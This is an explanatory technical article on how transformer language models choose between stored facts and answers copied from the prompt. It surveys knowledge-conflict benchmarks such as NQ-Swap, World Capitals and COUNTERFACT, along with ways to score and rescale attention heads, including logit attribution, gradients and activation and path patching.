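# Ablating attention heads and editing value matrices to locate and steer factual recall in transformers

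## How a transformer produces a stored answer or copies one from the prompt

A language model can answer a factual question from knowledge stored in its weights, the numbers set during training, or from the text of the prompt. When the two disagree, researchers call this a knowledge conflict. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) uses prompts in this format: "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Warsaw, which the model learned in training, is the stored answer. London is the in-context answer, which many papers call counterfactual because it is false. Since 2023, several groups have tried to find which parts of the network determine the model's answer, and to steer it by removing or rescaling those parts while the model runs.

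Such control is useful because either answer can be wrong. Stored facts go out of date, and a user who supplies a newer fact wants the model to use it. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, have in mind systems that supply newer facts by retrieving documents and pasting them into the prompt. But text in a prompt can also be wrong, sometimes because an attacker planted it there, and then the model should give its stored answer. Yu and colleagues mention both cases and add that an operator could turn an intervention on or off as needed while the model is running, without changing its weights.

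### From tokens to scores

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries for the GPT-2 models of 2019, on which much of this research rests). Each token position starts with a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2, that encodes the token and its place in the text. A stack of layers then updates that vector. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and an MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network), which works on each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector that was already there:

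x_i after the layer = x_i before the layer + attention output + MLP output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added. At the end, the model multiplies the residual stream by a vocabulary matrix, also called the unembedding matrix, to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A final step converts the logits to probabilities.

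The model's prediction comes only from the last position. In the Poland prompt, that position is the colon after "A", and the model favors Warsaw or London depending on which has the higher score there. For either city to score higher, the model must bring information about it to the colon or compute the answer there from information that has already arrived. Attention can move information between positions but MLP blocks cannot, so researchers looking for a switch between the two answers have concentrated on attention.

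The additive structure also makes the search feasible. Because the final vector is a sum, a researcher can measure how much one term contributed to the score of Warsaw, or delete the term and run the model again. The effects are not quite additive, though, because transformers rescale the residual stream before each block reads it, and an intervention also changes the outputs of later blocks.

### What one attention head adds

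An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small. Elhage and colleagues showed that the usual textbook description, in which the block joins the heads' results together and multiplies them by one large matrix, is equivalent to letting each head add its own contribution separately. For a single head, the contribution at position i is

output_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j

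The formula is easiest to read from the right. x_j is the residual stream at position j, which is either i itself or an earlier position. The value matrix W_V is a grid of learned weights that turns x_j into a shorter vector, the value vector v_j = W_V x_j, which has 64 numbers in GPT-2 small. The attention weight A_ij is a number between 0 and 1 for how much position i reads from position j. Σ_j sums the weighted value vectors of all available positions. The output matrix W_O expands this sum back to the full width of the residual stream, giving the head output.

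The head computes its attention weights separately, using two more learned matrices. One produces a "query" vector at position i, and the other produces a "key" vector at each position j. The better the key at position j matches the query, the larger the weight on that position. A softmax function then makes the weights for position i sum to one. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head reads from, and the product W_O W_V determines, fairly independently, what it writes based on them.

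The word "value" causes real confusion in this literature, because papers use it for three different objects. The value matrix W_V is part of the trained model and is the same for every prompt. A value vector v_j exists only while the model processes a particular prompt, and each head makes one per position. And Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, use "attention value" for a single entry A_ij of the attention matrix, which is neither of these but a plain number. (When papers describe MLPs as "key-value memories", the keys and values are different again.)

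The equation shows that multiplying the whole value matrix by a factor α multiplies every value vector by α, and therefore the entire head output, if one ignores the small constant terms that some models add. Multiplying a single attention weight A_ij changes only one term of the sum, so the head reads more or less from London, say, while its reading from Poland stays the same. Yu and colleagues rescaled value vectors, whereas Ortu and colleagues rescaled single attention weights, so their results are not interchangeable. In some newer architectures, editing a value matrix also affects more than one head. Llama 3, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, uses grouped-query attention. In that design, several heads share one value matrix.

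Attention heads are named by layer number, then head number. Yu and colleagues write 15.7 for head 7 in layer 15 of Pythia-1.4b, an open model with 24 layers of 16 heads. Other papers would write L15H7. L10H7 in GPT-2 small comes up often and is known for copy suppression, which means lowering the score of a token that the prompt already contains. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) describes it as the seventh head in the tenth layer, but the usual software counts from zero, which makes it the eighth head in the eleventh layer.

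### Recalling Warsaw

Without the false sentence, the prompt is just "The capital of Poland is". On the standard account, the model recalls the answer in two steps. First, early MLP layers enrich the residual stream at the position of the subject, Poland, with associated information. This presumably includes Warsaw, but also the language, the currency and much else. Later attention heads then extract the requested attribute and move it to the last position. This enrich-then-extract account goes back to two experiments on GPT models, from 2022 and 2023.

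*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, which runs the same prompt three times. In the clean run, the model receives a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts Seattle, and the researchers save all its internal activations. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, which usually spoils the answer. In the third run, they corrupt the subject again but restore the saved clean activation at one position and one layer. If the probability of Seattle recovers, the restored activation carried something the answer depends on.

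Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points by itself. MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6, while attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. In a further test Meng and colleagues restored a clean state but held the MLPs at that position to their corrupted output. The lowest layers then lost their effect, and nothing comparable happened when they held attention instead. They concluded that middle-layer MLPs store facts about a subject and that attention higher up copies the result to the last token. (They went on to overwrite single facts with a rank-one edit of MLP weights.)

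Causal tracing finds places where restoring information is enough to help, but it does not follow the information as it travels. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) tracked that movement with attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They took about 1,200 prompts that the model completes correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and prevented the last position from reading certain earlier ones. To do this, they set the relevant entry to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes A_ij zero in every head of the layer. They blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL, and five in the 28-layer GPT-J, because information could already have reached the last position in an earlier layer if they blocked only one.

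Cutting off the subject in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Cutting off the other words, which express the relation ("is owned by"), reduced it by 35% to 45%, and the effect was largest in earlier layers. So the last position receives the relation first, then the subject's information.

To see what the subject's position contains by then, Geva and colleagues multiplied its residual stream by the vocabulary matrix and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" these included Marvel, Stark and armor. In the upper layers, close to half of the top tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. That share fell by about 88% when the researchers zeroed ten consecutive early MLP outputs at that position, and by less than 30% when they zeroed attention outputs. This is the main evidence for the enrichment step, but it depends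 on reading intermediate vectors as though they were final ones, an approximation that is poor in early layers.

For the extraction step, they checked whether the top token in an attention block's output at the last position was already the model's final answer. In GPT-2 XL, this was true in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. The answer ranked first in these attention outputs but only about 1,000th on average among the tokens that the subject's vector favoured, so attention did more than pass along an answer that already stood out. In 30.2% of these cases (39.3% in GPT-J), the product of some head's value and output matrices already linked the subject's token to the answer.

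That last result matters for controlling recall through attention heads. If heads only transport facts, turning one down only blocks the transfer, but if some heads also store part of the association in their own weights, turning one of those down removes part of the memory. The evidence suggests that both happen, though the researchers computed the link from bare token embeddings rather than the enriched vectors that heads receive.

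### What later work kept and revised

The broad division between attention and MLPs is still the textbook view. Barez and colleagues describe attention as mainly routing information between positions and MLPs as often retrieving facts, and *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) presents the same picture in idealised form. The survey is more careful than the early papers about what such findings show, because large transformers are redundant and a component with a strong causal effect may be only a small part of the mechanism.

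The clearest evidence that this account may not apply to all models comes from Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), who repeated the main tests on 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* Causal tracing gave the familiar result for most GPT and LLaMA models. In the Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models distilled into Qwen, early attention layers at the subject's last token also had large effects. Other tests disagreed about how much attention matters. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, holding the most influential attention layer to its corrupted output reduced the tracing effect by only 8%, while doing the same to the MLP reduced it by 84%. Zeroing five consecutive attention layers, however, caused a substantial drop in factual predictions.

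Choe and colleagues trust the zeroing test because information can route around a single blocked attention layer, and they conclude that Qwen models store facts largely in early attention. That conclusion seems too strong, because early attention also passes information from the earlier tokens of a name like "Pietro Mennea" to its last token, so zeroing it may stop the model from assembling the name at all. Choe and colleagues list tokenisation among the possible causes. The pattern also doesn't follow model families neatly, since LLaMA-3.2-3B depended on early attention in the zeroing test too. It is safer to conclude that the early stage varies between models and that MLPs do not always carry it out alone.

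*Beyond Importance* (2026) reports a test on GPT-2 small that replaces a component's activation with the one from another prompt and measures how much the output changes. For the attention block in layer 9, the effect fell fivefold when the two prompts shared a subject, which fits late extraction of subject information. For the first MLP, sharing the relation mattered instead, reducing the effect from 0.214 to 0.081. So the first MLP also processes what the prompt is asking, a role the first account left out. Simply removing components hadn't revealed this role, and had ranked that MLP only ninth of 24.

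*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical reason not to expect attention and MLPs to divide the work of recall in one fixed way. It constructs two networks that select the right attribute of a subject. In the first, attention spreads its weight evenly and an MLP selects the attribute. The second has no MLP and uses one attention head per relation, with each head's value matrix extracting the part of the subject's vector that holds the attribute for that relation. Since both work, experiments are needed to determine which arrangement a trained model uses.

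### Copying London

To produce the in-context answer, the model needs a mechanism that finds London in the prompt and raises its score at the end, but it doesn't need a stored fact about Poland. The best-understood mechanism of this kind is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues discovered in two-layer transformers without MLPs. An induction head continues repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, the head raises B's score.

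To continue the sequence A B … A with B, a transformer uses two heads in different layers. The first head records at each position which token came just before it, so B's position records that it follows A. At the second A, the other head, called the induction head, attends to the position with that record and copies B's identity into its output. A single layer can't do this because the induction head needs the first head's output. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head attends to the token that followed the current one last time (prefix matching), and its output raises that token's logit (copying).

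Applied literally, the rule fails on the Poland prompt. The prompt ends in a colon, and the earlier colon, after "Q", is followed by "What", so a strict induction head would promote "What". The rule suits the prompts of Ortu and colleagues much better. In "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", the last word appeared earlier and was followed by "Google". Copying "London" from the Poland prompt requires a looser match, between a question about Poland's capital and an earlier statement of it. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads also do this kind of "fuzzy" matching, on similar as well as identical tokens. Their causal evidence, from removing heads, is strong for small models, but they acknowledged that their evidence for large models was correlational.

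*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) later revised this account by distinguishing two kinds of copying. It found that some heads copy the next token verbatim, while others attend to the end of a multi-token word and copy the word as a unit of meaning. The paper tested the distinction by replacing heads' activations with averages over unrelated text. Without the verbatim heads, Llama-2-7b could no longer copy lists of random tokens but could still translate words, and with 32 of those heads removed it paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have repeated exactly. Removing the word-level heads impaired translation but not verbatim copying. The results for the verbatim heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9b. A head that brings London to the final colon could therefore be moving a token or something closer to the idea of the city, and only moving the token is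 induction in the original sense.

### Both routes in one prompt

Jin and colleagues traced both kinds of answer in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using conflict prompts about capitals. Early MLPs again mattered most for enriching the input, and the last position again took in the question's relation and subject first. The stored and in-context answers then reached the last position by different routes. When GPT-2 XL gave the stored answer, stopping the last position from reading the false city in the middle-to-late layers made the stored answer more probable, and stopping it from reading the country in the same sentence made the stored answer less probable. In the Poland prompt, then, Warsaw would come mostly through "Poland" and London through "London", with different late heads carrying each. Ortu and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small by projecting the residual stream onto the vocabulary.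 In early layers, the stored answer's score was highest at the subject's position and the in-context answer's score was highest at its own position. The gap between the two scores at the last position appeared only after the fifth layer.

A model may give the stored answer by copying it from the prompt. Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL two statements, one naming the true capital and one naming a false capital. The model chose the true one 97.6% of the time, but their blocking test indicated that the last position had stopped extracting the capital from the subject and was copying it from the statement that named it. A test of recall against copying therefore has to keep the stored answer out of the prompt.

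## Building a test in which the two answers compete

A usable test must keep the stored answer out of the prompt. It must also use a fact the model has learned, since otherwise nothing competes with the false statement. The scorer must be able to tell which answer the model gave. Outputs that give neither answer need their own category, because an intervention can produce many of them.

### Swapping a name in a passage

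Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues developed much of this procedure in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), two years before Yu and colleagues published their attention-head experiments. They started from Natural Questions, which pairs search queries with Wikipedia passages, and kept the questions whose answer is a person, organisation, place, date or number. For example, one question asks whom the US fought in the First World War, and its passage mentions the declaration of war on Germany. They replaced Germany throughout the passage with Taiwan, another answer of the same type from the dataset, and asked the model again. They scored only the questions the model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage, and sorted its new outputs into the original answer, the substitute and "other". Later researchers call this kind of data NQ-Swap, and *What LLMs Do in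 the Shadows* (2026) still uses it.

A model that answers "Germany" when the original passage is in the prompt may be taking the answer from the passage, so their filter does not fully establish that the model has stored the fact. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* uses a stricter procedure, treating the model's output without the conflicting passage as the stored answer.

Longpre and colleagues examined a sample of 40 outputs from the "other" category. Nearly half were answers that appeared nowhere in the passage, but a fifth were one of the two expected answers in different words, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros", which exact matching had rejected.

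### World Capitals

Yu and colleagues replaced the passage with a single false sentence. Their World Capitals data lists 248 countries and territories with their capitals, plus six alternative names. They paired each country with the capitals of the others in the Poland format, which gave 62,992 prompts. That total equals 254 names times 248 capitals, so a few hundred prompts may state the true capital. The model writes a full sentence, and the researchers check whether it contains "London" or "Warsaw". This is easy to automate, but a reply that mentioned London only to reject it would presumably count as an in-context answer.

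They report that models give one of the two cities at least 80% of the time, depending on model size. But Pythia-1.4b, the model they intervened on most, gave the stored answer for 43% of the prompts, the in-context answer for 26%, and neither for the remaining 31%.

To explain which answer wins, Yu and colleagues counted how often each country and city appears in the Pile, the 210 million documents Pythia was trained on. Pythia gives the true capital more often for countries that appear frequently there, and it is less likely to repeat a false city that appears frequently. For example, it repeats Palikir, the capital of Micronesia, more readily than Beijing. Larger models, up to the 2.8 billion parameters tested, gave more stored answers. This increase appeared first for the most frequent countries and extended to rarer ones as the models grew.

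The effect of country frequency has two possible explanations. The model may store a stronger answer for common countries, which then wins the competition more often, or it may never have learned the capitals of rare ones. Yu and colleagues do not describe checking that the model knew each capital, and the list includes places as obscure as Akrotiri and Dhekelia, the British base areas on Cyprus, so missing knowledge could explain part of the trend.

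Longpre and colleagues had found a similar effect of size in T5, which they trained further to answer questions from passages. On questions whose answers had occurred in that training, they counted how often T5 gave the original answer rather than the substitute. The original answer's share of these responses rose from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion. When they replaced one person with another, T5 followed the passage more often if the substitute was popular, as measured by Wikipedia page views. This is the opposite of what Yu and colleagues later reported for the fame of the false answer. The two experiments differ in the model, the type of answer and the measure of fame, so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results.

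### The "Redefine:" prompts

To cover a wider range of facts, Ortu and colleagues used COUNTERFACT, Meng and colleagues' collection of almost 22,000 statements, each with a true and a false ending. They kept statements whose two endings are single tokens, so that they could read the answer from the model's next-token scores without searching generated text. They then put the word "Redefine" and the false version in front of the unfinished statement, as in the iPhone prompt above. They gave one set of 10,000 prompts to GPT-2 small and another to Pythia-6.9B.

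GPT-2 small scored the true token above the false one in 4% of the prompts, compared with 30% for Pythia-6.9B. The true token scored higher more often when the two tokens had similar meanings, and in Pythia-6.9B it did so for almost 45% of the most similar pairs. The choice of false answers therefore affects how hard the test is. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) uses the three candidates to which the model assigns the lowest probability. The model is unlikely to have learned these false statements in training, but the conflicts are probably less plausible.

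The 96% figure depends on the prompt's wording. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) replaced "Redefine" with five other openings in a cleaned set of 6,098 prompts for GPT-2 small. The model gave the true answer 5.0% of the time with "Redefine", and between 1.9% ("Review") and 6.4% ("Assess") of the time with the other openings. The share was 3.4% with "Fact Check", so the model repeated the false claim slightly more often when it was apparently asked to check it.

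Rewording the sentences had a larger effect. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* tried three sentence frames in every combination on the original 10,000 prompts. The standard wording produced 412 true answers. A frame beginning "Many people know" in both sentences produced 10, and a "Consider" frame followed by the standard wording produced 2,186. Whichever frame came first, repeating it in the second sentence gave fewer true answers than switching to another.

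Dotsinski and colleagues removed the repetition completely by turning the second sentence into a question: "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. What company developed iPhone? Answer:". With this format, GPT-2 small gave the true answer for 49.8% of 4,329 prompts. The comparison with 5.0% is rough because the facts weren't exactly the same, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. In the original format, the test mostly measures how strongly a small model tends to repeat a sentence it has just seen.

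### Flaws in the "Redefine:" data

Ortu and colleagues say they kept only prompts that each model completes correctly when the false sentence is absent. When Dotsinski and colleagues reran this check, the true token was GPT-2 small's top prediction for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, and Pythia-6.9B's for 9,137. For nearly half of the GPT-2 prompts, the model would not have given the true answer anyway, so a false completion is weak evidence about how recall and copying compete.

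The other flaw, which is worse for a study of recall, is that many prompts contain the true answer inside the subject. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* found this in 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts and 28.6% of the Pythia prompts. A model can name the maker of the "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007" by copying the first word. Such a prompt lets the model copy either the true answer from the name or the false one from the statement, so a true answer need not come from the weights. The paper suggests that selecting known facts caused the difference between the two datasets, because a small model gets facts right mostly when the name contains the answer. Products also dominate the GPT-2 prompts. Dotsinski and colleagues sorted them by topic, and more than half fell under vehicles or computers and electronics.

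Dotsinski and colleagues pooled the two sets and filtered them again for each model. This left the 6,098 GPT-2 prompts on which they tested the opening words, 10,697 prompts for Pythia-6.9B and 13,120 for the newer Llama 3.1 8B. The filtering removed facts that a model did not know, but not prompts whose subject contained the answer. Starting from other data can leave few prompts when the model is small. They extracted 8,346 statements from MQuAKE, another collection of facts with false alternatives. GPT-2 small completed about 500 of them correctly, and only 228 passed the remaining checks.

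### Coherent false passages

Misinformation rarely appears as a single false sentence or a passage with one name swapped. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give the example of a text in which London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C., perhaps because the rest of the text fit that answer.

They therefore had ChatGPT write false passages from scratch. First they asked each model a question without any evidence and recorded its answer and explanation. They then chose a competing answer of the same type, and ChatGPT wrote a passage arguing for it. A separate language model checked that each text supported its answer. Finally, they gave the model its own explanation as evidence and asked the question again. If the answer changed, they dropped the example, reasoning that the model had no firm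 stored answer. On PopQA, a set of questions about named people, places and works, they dropped between 2.3% and 16.6% of examples for this reason, depending on the model.

The models had mostly kept their stored answers when names were swapped but switched to the answers in the coherent passages. When a PopQA question came with two coherent passages for a different answer and none for the stored one, ChatGPT gave its stored answer only 3.7% of the time and GPT-4 8.9%, excluding "uncertain" replies.

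Xie and colleagues also kept examples in which the stored answer was wrong. One model named Martin Ransohoff as producer of the film *The Cardinal*, while the conflicting passage correctly named Otto Preminger. This fits the definition of a stored answer as whatever the model learned, but it ties the data to particular models. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) reuses the PopQA examples, now known as ConflictQA. GPT-4 gave the listed stored answers when Xie and colleagues built the set, so the paper tests each new model and keeps only the items that the model answers as listed. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) converts several existing benchmarks to the same two-answer form, treating the original answer as stored and the one that the conflict prompt supports as in-context.

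Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, compared the two kinds of conflict on six types of fact, including capitals, athletes' sports and company founders. With no false statement, Gemma-2b gave the true answer 78.1% of the time on average. One false sentence reduced this to 11.3%, and a coherent false paragraph reduced it to 0.2%. Llama-3-8B went from 78.7% to 11.0% and then 0.4%. Coherence may not fully explain the paragraph's larger effect, since the sample paragraph about France names Beijing as its capital and then repeats "Beijing" twice more. The averages also include facts the models got wrong even without a false statement.

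### Counting the outcomes

Suppose that a test gives S stored answers, C in-context answers and N outputs that are neither. Papers report success in two ways:

share of all prompts = S / (S + C + N)

share of two-answer prompts = S / (S + C)

Longpre and colleagues call the latter the memorization ratio. The ratio is useful for describing which answer a model prefers when it gives one of the two, but it is a poor measure of an intervention because it ignores N. The table shows an invented test with 100 prompts.

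| | Stored | In-context | Neither | Share of all prompts | Share of two-answer prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 40 | 50 | 10 | 40% | 44% |
| Intervention A | 60 | 35 | 5 | 60% | 63% |
| Intervention B | 36 | 4 | 60 | 36% | 90% |

Intervention A produces 20 more stored answers than the unaltered model. Intervention B produces four fewer and ruins more than half of the outputs, but it looks far better in the last column because it removes nearly all the in-context answers.

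Something similar happened with the question-and-answer prompts. After strengthening two heads in GPT-2 small, Dotsinski and colleagues report 94% stored answers and note that the total had shrunk. That percentage covers only the 2,751 stored and 175 in-context answers. Across all 4,329 prompts, the stored share was about 64%, which is still an improvement on 49.8%, but a much smaller one. The problem is easy to miss because they had dropped every prompt for which the unaltered model gave neither answer, so N started at zero and the two measures agreed before the intervention.

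Two further measures use the model's scores instead of its final answer:

logit difference = logit of the stored answer − logit of the in-context answer

Ortu and colleagues subtract in the other order, so a positive number in their paper means the false token is more likely. The logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, which makes it convenient for adding up the contributions of single heads. It also reveals shifts too small to change the answer. But like the share of two-answer prompts, it ignores probability that moves to other tokens. If the stored answer falls from a probability of 0.30 to 0.02 and the in-context answer from 0.60 to 0.01, the logit difference rises from −0.69 to +0.69, even though other tokens now hold 97% of the probability.

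The probability of the stored answer would reveal this failure, because it falls when other tokens become more likely. Li and colleagues measure the average change in probability when they rescale a component. But the average can rise even when few answers change, so it doesn't replace a count of outputs.

For answers of several tokens, *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* compares the two answers' average log-probability per token and counts the more likely one as the model's choice. By this measure, Qwen3-8B chooses the in-context answer 88% of the time on NQ-Swap with no intervention. Li and colleagues, who required an exact match, report only 18.5% to 38.7% for three other models. These results differ in both model and measure, and comparing two fixed answers misses cases where the model would generate a third answer.

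Tighidet and colleagues counted the three outcomes and also tracked how each prompt moved between them. They switched off 12 neurons in the last MLP layer of Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, and concluded that these neurons hold back copying from the prompt. Among prompts for which the model had given neither answer, 2.5% changed to the in-context answer, compared with 0.3% when they switched off random neurons. Among prompts for which it had given the stored answer, 0.4% changed to the in-context one, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. Counting only in-context answers would have shown the overall increase, but not that switching off the neurons had almost no effect on prompts where the model was already giving its stored answer.

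## Choosing which heads to intervene on

Pythia-1.4b has 384 attention heads, and GPT-2 XL has 1,200. Testing a single scaling factor on each Pythia-1.4b head with every World Capitals prompt would require generating about 24 million answers. Researchers therefore score the heads on a small sample of prompts and intervene only on those with the highest scores. The main scoring methods measure somewhat different things, so the highest-scoring heads in the same model can differ between methods.

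### Direct logit attribution

The cheapest method multiplies a head's output at the last position by the vocabulary matrix. Because the final residual stream is a sum, the result shows how much the head adds directly to each token's logit. If u_Warsaw and u_London are the vocabulary matrix's vectors for the two cities, the head's score is

direct effect = (u_Warsaw − u_London) · head output

A positive score means the head favours Warsaw. Because the head output is a sum over positions, the score also splits by the word the head reads from. For example, an invented model has a residual stream of only two numbers, with u_Warsaw = (2, 0) and u_London = (1, 1). One head puts an attention weight of 0.5 on "Poland", 0.25 on "London", and the rest on words that contribute nothing.

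| Read from | Added to the residual stream | Warsaw's logit | London's logit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 0.5 × (4, −2) = (2, −1) | +4 | +1 | +3 |
| London | 0.25 × (0, 4) = (0, 1) | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Whole head | (2, 0) | +4 | +2 | +2 |

This is a memory head on this prompt, even though what it reads from "London" favours London.

Yu and colleagues computed the whole-head score on 200 prompts, half of which had produced the stored answer and half the in-context answer. Scores varied between batches of five prompts, but some heads consistently favoured one answer. The researchers then rescaled each of these candidates on the same 200 prompts and kept the memory head and the context head that changed the most answers in the intended direction. So attribution gave them a shortlist, and a trial intervention decided. In Pythia-1.4b the memory head was 15.7. (Anyone repeating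 the work should check the context head, which the paper variously calls 19.14, 19.12 and 19.4.)

Scoring every head takes only one ordinary run per prompt, but the method misses any effect a head has through later layers. A head that causes a later head to attend to "Poland" may be essential to the answer and still score zero. This matters most in early layers, where much of the network has yet to process the head's output, so a low score there is weak evidence that a head is unimportant. The formula also omits the rescaling the model applies before computing logits.

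Vectors that are hard to interpret can still have strong effects. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that function vectors can steer a model even where the vocabulary matrix does not reveal the answer. These vectors are extracted from a model's activations and make it perform a task when added back. Yu and colleagues also found that rescaling a second memory head worked about as well, though its weights were harder to interpret in terms of vocabulary.

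### Gradient-based importance

A gradient measures how quickly the model's output changes when a number inside the model changes slightly. One backward pass through the network computes it for all heads, including their effects through later layers. Jin and colleagues first scored heads this way:

importance = average of | h · ∂L/∂h |

Here h is the head's result before the output matrix is applied, and L is the loss, which is low when the model gives the target answer a high probability. The product estimates how much the loss would change if h shrank to zero, assuming the slope stayed constant. To find memory heads, they took prompts on which the model gives the stored answer, computed the importance with Warsaw as the target, and subtracted the importance with London as the target. To find context heads, they used prompts on which the model gives the in-context answer and swapped the two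 targets.

The absolute value discards the sign, so a head that lowers Warsaw's score can look as important for Warsaw as one that raises it. Jin and colleagues objected instead that the gradient mixes the target head's contribution with the influence of other heads. This is a problem for someone who wants to know what a head does by itself, but less clearly so for someone who plans to remove the head, because removing it also changes what later heads do.

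### Activation patching

Activation patching measures an intervention's effect directly instead of estimating it from the gradient. Like causal tracing, it copies saved activations between a clean run and a corrupted one, but the corrupted run can use a second prompt instead of noise. For example, the clean run could use the Poland prompt, and the corrupted run could use the same prompt with both instances of "Poland" changed to "France". M is some measure of the answer, such as Warsaw's logit minus London's.

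Inserting a head's corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the head is needed. If M falls, the model depended on the clean activation. Inserting the clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is enough to bring Warsaw back, and researchers usually report the share of the gap that it closes:

share restored = (M_patched − M_corrupted) / (M_clean − M_corrupted)

Corrupting a component and restoring it can give opposite results. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows this with a circuit of two components, A and B. If the answer requires both, corrupting either one spoils it, but restoring only one does nothing because the other is still corrupted. If either is enough, restoring one brings the answer back, but corrupting only one does nothing because the other still works. Backup heads, which take over when another head fails,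 resemble the second case, so a search that only corrupts heads can overlook them.

Restoring a late component can also hide the earlier components it depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron detects the pair. Restoring the neuron alone recovers the answer, because its saved activation already reflects the head's output.

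Researchers can also average the clean activation over many prompts before inserting it. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) does this with lists of word pairs. A clean list pairs opposites, such as "hot" with "cold", and a corrupted list pairs unrelated words, such as "house" with "cold". Each head's score is

causal indirect effect = P(correct word | corrupted list, averaged clean activation inserted) − P(correct word | corrupted list)

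In conflict tests, patching can misidentify which head resolves the conflict. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) studies prompts whose examples contradict one another. Some heads detect the contradiction, and later heads resolve it. Giving one of the earlier heads its activation from a consistent prompt removes the contradiction, so the later heads have nothing to resolve and the earlier head appears to have resolved it. The paper therefore uses direct logit attribution. But if the aim is only to change the answer, the earlier head is a good place to intervene, and direct logit attribution may miss it.

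The cost is one extra run per head for every prompt. For GPT-2 XL, 200 prompts would take 240,000 patched runs.

### Estimating patching effects with gradients

To avoid running every patch, researchers often use attribution patching, which multiplies the gradient of M by the difference between the two activations:

estimated effect = ∇M · (a′ − a)

Here a is the activation in the run being changed and a′ is its replacement. Unlike the importance score of Jin and colleagues, this estimate keeps the sign and refers to a specific change of prompt. It assumes that M changes linearly between a and a′. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the error to how later parts of the network respond to the patch. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimate with the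 component's own curvature produced errors above 750%, larger than those of the uncorrected estimate.

Their alternative adds a second-order term computed through the whole network. Dividing the size of that term by the size of the original estimate gives a reliability score. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate, or the sign may be wrong. Researchers can then correct only the doubtful heads, which takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version that applies the correction in five steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

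The uncorrected gradient estimate fails more often in some models than in others. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared it with real patching in two models that control robots from images and text. In GR00T N1.7, the correlation between the two was 0.946. In π0.5, changing direction words had a negative effect under real patching, but the gradient estimate was the largest positive effect of any change tested.

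### Path patching

In ordinary activation patching, every later component responds to the patch. Jin and colleagues wanted to measure a head without the responses of other heads, so they turned to path patching, which takes three runs. To score context heads, they proceed as follows:

1. Run the original prompt, "The capital of Poland is London", followed by the question, and save the activations of all heads.
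2. Run a corrupted prompt in which a placeholder for an unknown word replaces "London", and save the activations again.
3. Run the original prompt once more, giving the target head its activation from the second run while holding every other head at its activation from the first.

The score is the drop in London's lead over Warsaw:

S_context = average of [(P(London) − P(Warsaw)) in run 1 − (P(London) − P(Warsaw)) in run 3]

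For memory heads, the placeholder replaces "Poland" in both the statement and the question, "London" stays in the prompt, and the score uses Warsaw's lead instead of London's. The score therefore measures how much the head depends on which country the question is about.

Path patching, as described, freezes only the other heads, so a change to one head can reach the output either directly or through MLPs. The score therefore measures the head's own contribution and excludes its effects on other heads. This makes it a poor match for the planned intervention, because when Jin and colleagues later removed heads, the remaining ones could change in response. Even so, removing heads chosen by path patching controlled the answer better in most of their tests than removing heads chosen by gradient.

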